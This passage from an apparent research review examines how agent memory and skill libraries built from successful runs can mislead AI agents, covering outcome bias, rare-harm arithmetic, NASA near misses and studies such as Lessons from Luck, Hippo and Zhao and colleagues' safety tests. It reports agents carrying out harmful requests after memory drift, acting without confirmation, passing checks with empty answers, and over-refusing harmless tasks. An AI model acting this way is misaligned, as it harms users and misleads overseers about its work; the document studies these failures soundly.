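Stronger models may be better at putting the policy first, as Fable 5's low rates suggest. But *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that, among agents given misleading memories, stronger models had a larger absolute loss than weaker ones when both followed the memories about equally often.

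Memory can also make a policy more effective. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a requirement can stop influencing an agent during a long task, even while it is still in the prompt. They added a second agent that keeps notes on requirements, facts and earlier attempts, and decides when to remind the first. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on tau2-bench from 55.0% to 61.8%. A railway could similarly remind its agent to open the fare conditions before every cancellation.

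But reminding the agent of the rule may not be enough. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect of the earlier decision, and did more than restating the rule where they compared the two. The agents had trouble applying the rule to the item in front of them, and with the label they didn't have to. The fare conditions for Ben's ticket include such a label, "non-refundable", but the stored workflow goes straight from finding the booking to cancelling the ticket, so an agent that follows it never opens the page where the label appears.

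## Risky actions that happened to end well

An agent can do the intended task, break no rules and get the right result, yet still have made a bad decision. Suppose an agent has to change the structure of a customer database. Nobody has told it to make a backup first, and it doesn't. The change works, and the database ends up as the customer wanted. This is a lucky success, an attempt that ended well although the decision behind it was unsound given what the agent knew. The railway agent was also lucky, because it cancelled Anna's ticket without knowing whether it was refundable.

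### Judging a decision by its result

Taking a risk can be the right decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Whether that was a good decision depends on the odds and on what the man stood to gain or lose, and these were the same whether he survived or not.

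Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate this decision and others on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70. This is outcome bias, which means letting the result affect how you judge a decision even when you have all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The original sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the bias again.

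A physician might know things that the students didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 lower when they learned that he would have won the gamble.

Many participants agreed that they shouldn't judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that turned out well.

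Outcome-based admission has the same mistake built in. If two agents skip the backup for the same reasons and only one loses data, the rule discards that agent's attempt and stores the other.

Results can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. This use matters less for agents, because the trajectory shows a judge what the agent observed. Results can also improve estimates of the odds in similar cases, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives information about its contents. This second use matters more for a memory, which is meant to help with similar tasks later. But a single success gives very little information about the odds of a rare harm.

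### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that changing a database without a backup destroys data 2% of the time. If the success check detects any loss, a single attempt will pass 98% of the time. If someone starts out thinking the method is equally likely to carry this risk or no risk, one clean run should lower their probability that it is risky from 50% to 49.5%. After 50 clean runs, the probability would still be 27%.

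Storing the method means taking the risk many times. If p is the probability of harm in each use and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one harm in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to show that a method is reasonably safe. To be 95% confident that the harm rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs that such a streak would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

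(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, n is 299.

| Harm rate per use | Chance of passing one check | At least one harm in 10 uses | At least one harm in 50 uses | Clean runs for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 2% | 98% | 18% | 64% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 10% | 90% | 65% | 99% | 29 |

By this standard, a single clean run supports 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below 95%.

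As with the skipped fare check, a success filter does little to keep such methods out of a library and can even favour them slightly. Suppose half of all attempts skip the backup, and the only failures are the 5% of careful attempts that run out of time because they made one. Then about 51.3% of the stored attempts will have skipped the backup.

How much these numbers matter depends on how bad the harm would be. If skipping the backup saves a minute and losing the data would mean losing 100 hours of work, a 2% risk loses two hours on average to save one minute. If the database holds only test data that anyone can regenerate in seconds, skipping the backup may be the better decision, but the success label is the same in both cases.

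The 64% figure also assumes that the uses are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the method always destroys data at 2% of companies and never does at the others. An agent that works for just one company then has a 2% chance of causing this harm, however often it repeats the method. But if 50 different companies each use the entry once, the chance of at least one harm is still 64%. Hundreds of runs without data loss at one company would be almost no evidence that the method is safe at another.

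### Near misses in organisations

Organisations also have to learn from attempts that could have gone badly. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as an event that had a substantial chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not.

People tend to count near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

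In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of disaster.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley and colleagues studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions.

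A success label encourages the first interpretation. A library could support the second by recording that the database change worked but that the agent had no backup in case it failed. These experiments tested people, so they don't show whether such a record would make a language model more careful.

NASA's space shuttle programme is the best-known case of an organisation growing used to near misses. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the shuttle's boosters. As Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts, hot gas got past the primary O-ring on several flights, especially in cold weather, but the secondary ring held each time. NASA waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying. In January 1986, after a launch in unusually cold weather, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

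The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as departures from norms, here safety protocols, becoming ingrained in an organisation. Engineers had tried to fix the problem, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see it as an acceptable risk. *System Effects*, Vaughan's chapter on the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, adds that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Anomalies were normal, so neither the damaged O-rings nor the foam debris later involved in the loss of *Columbia* stood out as a warning.

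The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. By the calculation above, 24 safe returns show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of flights would end in disaster. The damaged seals were therefore much better evidence of the risk than the safe landings.

Accident histories can themselves be biased by outcome, because a programme that tolerated similar problems without an accident would attract less attention. Baron and Hershey similarly note that people don't usually set up commissions to investigate decisions that turned out well. The near-miss experiments are better evidence of a general tendency because they compared people who had seen different results.

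Agents that rely on a skill library could be in a worse position than NASA's engineers, who knew about the damaged seals and could argue about them. If an agent stores only the steps for changing a database, later agents have no record that the first attempt was risky.

### Lessons written after good and bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether luck can affect an agent's later choices through the lessons the agent writes. The study used 256 invented situations, called worlds. Each had a routine task, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Both cost the same to use. Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that one more success or failure could not change which tool was better.

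Nakayashiki then wrote four versions of a previous run for each world. The agent chose the better tool in two of them and the worse tool in the other two, and each choice succeeded once and failed once. The failures were temporary errors that gave no information about the tool's reliability.

A language model read one of these runs and wrote a lesson from it, using ReasoningBank's separate prompts for successes and failures. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The item was usually a lesson, but some sessions received an irrelevant fact or a bare instruction to use the worse tool, for comparison. Nakayashiki published the protocol in advance and ran the experiment on 11 models, collecting 90,084 valid answers.

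The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after each kind of luck. The last two columns are for lessons written under the changed instructions described below.

| Previous run | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, standard instructions | Lesson, with note on judging decisions | Lesson, same instructions for both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by chance | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
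| Worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After an unlucky failure, a lesson from that failure made the models far more likely to abandon the better tool. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki compared how much the previous result changed the choice with the lesson and with the irrelevant fact. When the better tool had succeeded, the worse-tool rate was 0.1% with either item, so the effect was

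(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The lesson had this effect only when models also learned of the failure. When they read the same lesson after hearing that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the record described failures as independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where it didn't mention independence. In the latter half, the better tool could still have been broken, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake, even though the lesson provided no new evidence that it was broken.

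The models also differed widely. After an unlucky failure and the lesson written about it, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. Each model read its own lessons, so the difference could come from how the models wrote the lessons or how they used them.

In one of Qwen's cases, the lesson advised trying the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. That is sensible when a task has just gone wrong, but in the next session Qwen applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool, which had succeeded 196 times out of 365, compared with 309 for the better one. When its memory held the irrelevant fact instead of the lesson, Qwen chose the better tool and cited those figures. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised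 staying with the more reliable tool.

### Why the lucky success did so little

In this experiment, lucky successes had almost no effect. This is evidence against the simple account in which an agent stores a bad method because it happened to work and then repeats it. The harmful lessons came from failures, which outcome-based admission would have discarded, so a library that stored only successes would have done better here than one that also learned from failures.

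A success filter would also have favoured the better tool, because it would quite often reject a method that fails about 40% of the time, though not one that only rarely causes harm.

The models' memories could affect their choices. After a lucky success, a bare instruction to use the worse tool led them to choose it 12.0% of the time, although four models made nearly all of these choices. DeepSeek was an exception to the main result. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds when it had the lesson from the lucky success and in none when it had the irrelevant fact.

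A more likely explanation is that the models could tell from the prompt that the worse tool had been lucky. The prompt contained hundreds of past results for each tool and described this record as authoritative. Agents in ordinary use rarely have such a record. The agent that changes a database has no log of 300 earlier changes made without a backup, and it may rely on its memory because it has no better evidence. Nakayashiki didn't test models without the record and presents the result as an upper limit on the effect in this setting, which doesn't prove that lucky successes are harmless.

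Besides luck, the two kinds of previous run also differed in whether the scripted agent explained its choice. When it chose the better tool, it said that this tool was more reliable, but it gave no reason for choosing the worse one, so a lesson-writing model had no mistaken argument to repeat. A real agent might explain that a backup was unnecessary because the change was small, and that reasoning could end up in a lesson. Each model also read only one lesson, once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several lucky successes support the same method.

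Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the difference between the two results. After a failed attempt, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent another failure, which assumes that something about the attempt was wrong. Nakayashiki tried two changes to reduce this problem.

One change was a short note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This lowered the worse-tool rate after an unlucky failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change replaced the two prompts with a single prompt for both results and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%, but the experiment doesn't show whether the single prompt or the added instruction helped.

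Neither change worked for every model. The note lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate from 12.5% to zero but Qwen's only from 39.1% to 33.1%, while the single prompt lowered Qwen's to 6.6%. Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 19% under all three sets of instructions. None of the failures in the study signalled a lasting problem with a tool, so the study also does not rule out that these changes would stop a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

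### A lucky answer on GitLab

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that uses an LLM judge to look for successes reached through poor reasoning. In its web-agent runs on WebArena, the benchmark accepted 7,937 attempts as successful, and the judge flagged 412 of these (about 5%) as flukes. On the map site, it flagged 14% of accepted attempts.

In 345 of the 412 flagged attempts, the agent gave no answer. Some WebArena questions have no valid answer, and the stored response for them is "N/A". An agent that gives up halfway and returns nothing can therefore get the same label as one that searches carefully and finds that nothing matches. In one example, the benchmark accepted an empty answer from an agent that had looked at a list of projects, noted that it still needed to check the user's contributions, and stopped.

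The judge's flags seem mostly right. Two people reviewed 200 of the accepted attempts, 100 that the judge had flagged as flukes and 100 that the judge had passed as genuine. They reached a clear verdict on 94 of the flagged attempts and confirmed 86 as flukes. They also found 3 flukes among the attempts the judge had passed.

Song and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier version of their system stored a lesson from an unsupported answer of this kind. The task was to find the GitLab repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The system stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. It then retrieved this lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers were real repositories. The agent answered "N/A" and failed in all eight attempts at each task.

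The advice was correct, since "N/A" is the right answer if no repository qualifies, but it didn't include a way to check whether any did. A later version of the system stored a different lesson, which was to open the agent's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks and a fourth related one.

The difference is striking, but the lucky successes may not have caused it. In the earlier version, the model that wrote the lesson could read the benchmark's stored answer, which may be why it built its advice around "N/A". The later version removed lucky successes from the examples of good attempts and also hid the stored answer from the model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The comparison also covers only the two lessons, so it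 doesn't show how often the agent would have failed with no lesson. The 24 failures are weaker evidence than 24 independent results, because the agent was using the same lesson on closely related tasks each time.

Still, the GitLab case suggests that a lucky success might do more harm when the agent has to look for the evidence against it. In Nakayashiki's experiment, that evidence was already in the prompt. On GitLab, the agent had to open the list of projects and sort it to discover that "N/A" was wrong, and its memory contained an answer that it could give without looking.

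## Why a library of successes has no examples of stopping

In the cases so far, the memory contained something it should not have. A library can also mislead an agent because of what it lacks, even if every stored attempt was careful and within the rules.

Sometimes an agent should stop instead of completing a task, for example by refusing a harmful request, asking the user a question or handing the case to a person. If the success check passes only completed tasks, these attempts count as failures and outcome-based admission discards them, leaving the library with only examples in which the agent carried on.

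Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests and should refuse 50 of them. It refuses 45 and carries out the other 5. If the only test for admission is whether the agent did what the user wanted, the library will contain those 5 attempts and none of the 45 refusals. The agent handled this kind of request correctly 90% of the time, but every stored example of it shows the wrong decision. If the agent had refused all 50, the library would have no examples of such requests. It would still hold hundreds of completed harmless tasks, some of them quite similar to a harmful request.

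The size of this effect depends on whether an agent can pass the check by stopping. In some tau-bench and WebArena tasks, it can pass by declining to act or answer. But a check that accepts stopping can also pass an agent that gave up, as happened with the empty answers on WebArena.

Learning from failures as well as successes doesn't necessarily supply the missing examples, because a correct refusal labelled a failure may produce a lesson against refusing. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), one memory-writing prompt for customer-service tasks lists stopping or transferring the customer too early among the faults that need a lesson. The prompt also covers skipped eligibility checks and missing confirmations, so it doesn't simply favour completion. But if the benchmark wrongly marked a transfer as a failure, the model could write a warning against a sound decision.

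### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience with harmless tasks makes agents more willing to carry out harmful ones. The study used two of the memory systems described earlier, AWM and ReasoningBank, on seven models with fixed weights.

For web tasks, AWM built its workflows from WebArena's 812 tasks and then stopped learning. ReasoningBank kept learning as it worked through 106 tasks on WebArena's forum site. For household tasks, both systems learned from 269 harmless instructions in SafeAgentBench, a benchmark set in a simulated home.

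The agents then faced new requests, with three memory entries in the prompt at each step. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, in categories such as click fraud and fake identities. The web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases that cover a wider range of risks. SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household instructions, such as lighting a candle and putting it in a cabinet. The table shows how often each agent acted unsafely before and after it received AWM's workflows, as judged by GPT-4o.

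| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
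| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 11.9 points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench. Some individual increases are small (Claude's on BrowserART is six tasks), but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

ReasoningBank had a similar effect. Unsafe behaviour rose soon after the agents began to learn and stayed above its starting level in every model. In a longer run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a lasting but fairly modest increase.

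In the household tests, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe with seven or nine retrieved entries in its prompt than with one or three. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend with GPT-4o on web tasks.

### What in the memory causes the change

Long prompts can make models less reliable, whatever the text is about. To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues removed the memory entries and lengthened the agent's ordinary instructions by the same amount, mostly by restating them. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate was 37% at the start, 51% with ReasoningBank's memory and 38% with the longer instructions. The average rates for the five models tested were 41.2%, 53.4% and 42.6%. In the household tests they were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%.

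This is good evidence that length alone isn't responsible, but it doesn't show which feature of the memories is, because the control replaced them with restated instructions rather than a different kind of memory. The text around the entries may also have mattered. In the household examples, it included an instruction to discuss whether to use each memory "and then take action", which could discourage a refusal by itself.

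Zhao and colleagues also had three annotators examine cases in which an agent responded safely without memory but unsafely with it. The annotators gave each case one main cause:

- **Sensitive execution:** the memory described an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in this one.
- **Standard execution:** the memory gave a general routine for completing tasks, such as opening something and then placing an object inside.
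- **Format recovery:** the memory mainly helped the agent produce a well-formed plan, which it had failed to do before.

In the candle case, which the annotators classed as sensitive execution, one memory contained advice to find and activate "key components such as lighting". The agent decided this applied to the candle and planned to light it and put it in the cabinet. In a case of standard execution, the agent was told to open a cabinet and break a window. It cited a memory about following a sequence of steps, then planned to do both.

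On BrowserART, 45% of GPT-4o's cases were sensitive execution, 50% standard execution and 5% format recovery. Format recovery was more common in the household tests, at 18% to 39% of cases depending on the model. In format recovery cases, the agent had previously been safe only because its plan was badly formed, so part of the measured rise reflects greater competence rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

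The annotators' sorting is weaker evidence about causes than the length control. They had to choose one of three ways memory could have led to the unsafe response, and had no option for saying that memory played no part. ReasoningBank's agents also ran at a setting that makes responses vary, so some responses may have changed by chance.

### Refusals after practice on software bugs

Shao and colleagues found a much larger change in a coding agent. They ran SE-Agent, which distils strategies from its past attempts, on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified in three rounds. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights didn't change. They then gave the agent the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

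Without memory, the model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%), and the other one counted as a successful attack (0.6%). With the strategies from the software problems, it refused 87 (54.4%), and 33 counted as successful attacks (20.6%). The other 40 responses were neither, and many of them probably contained irrelevant or incomplete code.

The prompt changed along with the memory. Before, it described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also stated several times that the model could learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks" to help with the current one. Shao and colleagues didn't control for this wording or the longer prompt, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the strategies. When they added their reminder to treat memories as references, refusals recovered to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The wording around a memory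 matters, but the reminder didn't undo most of the damage.

### Storing refusals as well

One remedy is to add the missing examples. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to ReasoningBank's harmless experience. They sorted the additions by hand so that one memory received only refusals of the harmful tasks, another received only attempts that carried them out, and a third received both.

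With GPT-4o on the web, the memory of completed harmful tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Both memories with refusals largely prevented this, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because of over-refusal, which means declining requests it should carry out. Three other models had similar results in the household tests. The refusal-only memory gave the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour, and the mixture fell between the other two on both safety and usefulness.

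A stored refusal can mislead an agent in the same way as a stored success. If the entry records that the agent refused a request but not what made the request harmful, a later agent may refuse any request that looks similar.

*Membrane* (2026) suggests that a better-designed memory can reduce this problem. It adds a memory that contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones to a guard, a model that decides whether to block a request. On two sets of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, the memory cut false refusals by more than 40%, while the guard blocked almost the same share of harmful requests as before (89.7% against 89.5%). The result shows that adding safety examples need not increase over-refusal, although a guard only has to classify requests, which is easier than deciding partway through a task whether to continue.

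### Pausing to remove a hazard

Sometimes an agent should stop to deal with a hazard and then finish the task, rather than refuse it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied household agents whose goals were harmless but whose surroundings contained hazards. An agent that has to put an apple on a dusty plate, for example, should stop to wipe the plate first.

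The IS-Bench benchmark measures how often an agent completes its task and how often it does so with every hazard dealt with. GPT-5.2 completed 78.0% of tasks but only 28.0% safely. If a library had stored every task GPT-5.2 completed, about 64% of the entries would have come from attempts that left a hazard in place. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed more tasks (88.0%) but fewer safely (25.8%), the figure would have been 71%.

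General warnings helped but could also make agents too cautious. When Sima and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a list of safety tips and told it to reason about safety at each step, the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 18.4% to 30.2%, but the share it completed at all fell from 69.3% to 57.6%. Their system gives advice only when a rule detects a hazard, and it learns from both successful and failed attempts to remove hazards. With this system, the model completed 71.3% of tasks overall and 48.7% safely.

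The agent had to learn both how and when to pause. Its early advice led it to deal with some hazards too soon, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full. After 60 practice tasks, it safely completed 42.2% of a separate set of tasks, up from 20.0% with its initial memory. Its total completions also rose slightly.

When the memory held only individual past cases, without general guidance drawn from them, safe completions reached just 21.3%. Adding a few examples of well-handled hazards to an ordinary library might therefore achieve little. Sima and colleagues also assume that the task is worth finishing, so their method doesn't teach an agent to refuse a harmful one.

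### Memory for questions with no answer

Memory can also make agents more willing to stop. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents both ordinary questions and questions that can't be answered, for example because they rest on a false premise. Agents could respond acceptably to an unanswerable question by declining, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification. The agents could search Wikipedia, and each memory came from 200 training questions.

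On KUQ, one of the question sets, DeepSeek-V3.2 responded acceptably to 19.5% of the unanswerable questions without memory and 35.8% with AWM. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. Qwen3-235B's acceptable responses rose from 20.2% to 31.0% with AWM, but two of the study's other three memory systems made Qwen slightly worse.

AWM made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests after they learned from harmless web tasks, but more likely to decline a question after they learned from a set that included unanswerable ones. Although declining an unanswerable question is a different skill from refusing to do harm, the contrast suggests that the tasks an agent learns from matter at least as much as the memory system.

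Tan and colleagues also compared memories containing only successes with memories containing the same number of failures. When the entries were short summaries of past attempts, successes led to a much higher rate of acceptable responses. DeepSeek's rate was 52.3% with successes and 22.8% with failures, and Qwen's was 31.8% and 19.8%. When each entry was a one-sentence principle, failures worked slightly better for DeepSeek and clearly better for Qwen, although the results varied a lot between runs.

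Tan and colleagues probably counted a suitable refusal as a success, so their successes would have included examples of stopping. That would explain the apparent contradiction between this result and the idea that a library of successes discourages stopping. This is an inference, because they don't say how they labelled attempts at unanswerable questions when building the memories.

Too much caution was harmful here as well. With AWM's memory and an explicit instruction to abstain if it couldn't give a valid answer, DeepSeek's rate of acceptable responses on KUQ reached 81.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 41.8%.

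### The success filter or any memory of tasks

The success filter probably doesn't cause most of the harm in these experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests and Shao and colleagues' coding test, the memories were built from harmless tasks that gave the agents little reason to refuse, so even a memory that kept every attempt would have contained few or no correct refusals. ReasoningBank also keeps lessons from failures, yet it raised unsafe behaviour on BrowserART by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 11.6 for AWM, across the five models that Zhao and colleagues report in both settings.

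Other memories without a success filter can make agents less careful. As described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that a note about skipping confirmation in a minor task led agents to act without asking in serious ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied eight memory designs in simulated office assistants and found that, on the same test requests, violations caused by memory became more common as the agent's history grew.

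Still, a record of only successes may add to the problem. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful changes in memory, describes agents that gave overly optimistic advice because their memories included the gains from risky investments but none of the losses. Other agents followed a successful workflow to the end even when that meant sharing passwords. These observations of the agents' responses don't show how the same agents would have behaved with a more complete record.

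To measure the filter's own effect, researchers would need to give an agent a mixture of requests, including some that it should refuse, and build two libraries from the same attempts. One would store only completed tasks. The other would store the same number of attempts chosen at random, whatever their result. Let H be the share of new harmful requests that the agent carries out with each library, or with no memory. Then

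H(successes) − H(none) = [H(random) − H(none)] + [H(successes) − H(random)]

The first bracket is the effect of having any memory of past tasks, and the second is the effect of the filter. The entries would need the same format and similar lengths. A third library, whose success check also passed correct refusals, would show whether a better check could solve the problem. The researchers would also have to measure performance on harmless tasks, since a library could lower H by making the agent refuse everything.

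No published study appears to have made this comparison, though Zhao and colleagues' test with added refusals comes closest. If an agent refused every harmful request, a memory that kept all its attempts would resemble their refusal-only version, while a success filter would leave only the harmless tasks. Their results suggest that the filter makes an agent less safe once harmful requests arrive, and also less likely to refuse harmless ones. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the entries by hand, and the memories with refusals drew on 50 more tasks than the harmless memory.

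## Repeating the outcome test before and after storage

The most common way to make a library more reliable is to apply the same success check more often. A system can run a candidate entry again before storing it, on the original task or on new ones. It can also store the entry first and then count how often it leads to success. Either way, the check still tests only the result, so more runs help with only some flaws.

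### Replay on the original task

ASI's second run, described earlier, removes code that doesn't work, and it can also remove many false successes if the judge's mistakes vary from run to run. In the earlier example, an agent succeeded on 35% of attempts and the judge passed 85% of successes and 20% of failures, so about 30% of the stored entries came from failures. Suppose that a method that worked will work again, a method that failed will fail again, and the judge's two verdicts are independent. If both runs have to pass, the share of entries from failures falls to

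(0.65 × 0.2²) / (0.65 × 0.2² + 0.35 × 0.85²) = 9%

In practice the verdicts probably aren't independent, because a product name that misleads a judge once will probably mislead it again. If the judge repeats every verdict, the share stays at 30%.

A second run can also confirm a wrong conclusion. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng et al., 2026) describes a case from ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot and saves lessons for later tasks. Before ASPIRE stores a lesson, a fresh instance of the model reads its description and tries to reproduce it. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The program failed from all 15 starting states, and the agent concluded that a narrow, top-heavy bottle couldn't be placed there. The fresh instance followed the description, also failed, and judged the lesson sound. ASPIRE stored the lesson,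 and the agent cited it on the next task in the same scene, where the robot then failed all 50 final tests. Another run of ASPIRE showed that the lesson was false, since the robot put the same bottle in the basket 88% of the time.

### Replay on other tasks

Sun and colleagues' own system, Skeptic, still requires the fresh instance to reproduce the repair, and it also requires the program behind a lesson to succeed from at least 8 of the 15 starting states. This rule would have kept out the lesson about the bottle. A separate service counts the successes from the run records, and the agents can't edit the library themselves.

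With this rule alone, success on 60 simulated tasks rose from 70.1% to 81.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two full runs of ASPIRE differed by 13 points. The gain also appeared only after the system returned to tasks it had done badly on. On first attempts, success was lower with the rule (54.0%) than without it (61.3%). The agents still wrongly declared almost as many tasks impossible (16, compared with an average of 19.5), but fewer of those tasks remained unsolved at the end (8 instead of 14).

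Testing from many starting states is a good way to exclude methods that usually fail. A method that works 30% of the time has a 30% chance of passing a single test, but only a 5% chance of succeeding in at least 8 of 15 tests.

However, a threshold like this treats all failures alike. That may be fine for a simulated robot that misses a basket, but a database change that destroyed data in 7 of 15 trials would also pass. If the change destroyed data only 2% of the time, 15 trials would have a 74% chance of showing no harm.

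A program can even succeed from most starting states without doing what the task seems to require. In one of Skeptic's runs, the robot had to turn off a stove. The program closed the gripper on the knob without rotating it, yet succeeded from 12 of the 15 starting states, perhaps because the grip nudged the knob. This was well above the threshold, but the agent decided the task was blocked and gave up on it.

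Other systems change more than the starting state when they repeat a test. *VeriSkill* (2026), which develops skills for proving programs correct, first reruns the agent on the cases that prompted a change to a skill. It then tries other cases with the same kind of failure. Finally, it uses a separate validation set, on which the changed skill must raise the success rate.

*CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new robot skill on separate configurations that vary the object's shape, the starting pose, the moving parts and the viewpoint. It also checks the physical result of each part of an attempt, so if a robot opens a drawer correctly but then fails to fetch the mug, the system can still learn from the drawer opening.

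### Comparing results with and without an entry

An agent might pass every test with a new entry and have passed them all without it. To find out whether the entry helps, a system can compare the two. If R is the success rate on held-out tasks, M is the current library and s is a new skill, the gain is

R(M ∪ {s}) − R(M)

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, built a system with two gates around this comparison. New skills start outside the agent's prompt. To pass the first gate, a skill needs to meet three conditions:

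- it has the required format;
- adding it doesn't lower the success rate on 14 held-out tasks;
- a language model finds no invented facts, contradictions with other skills or unsafe advice in it.

The second gate tests skills in combination, because two skills that are harmless separately can contain conflicting advice. It adds skills one at a time and keeps each one only if the success rate of the whole set rises.

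Shang and colleagues ran the system for five rounds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. They compared it with an ungated version that stored every skill the agent wrote.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Skills in the prompt after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 48% | 62% | 50% | 179 |
| Both gates | 52% | 62% | 72% | 37 |

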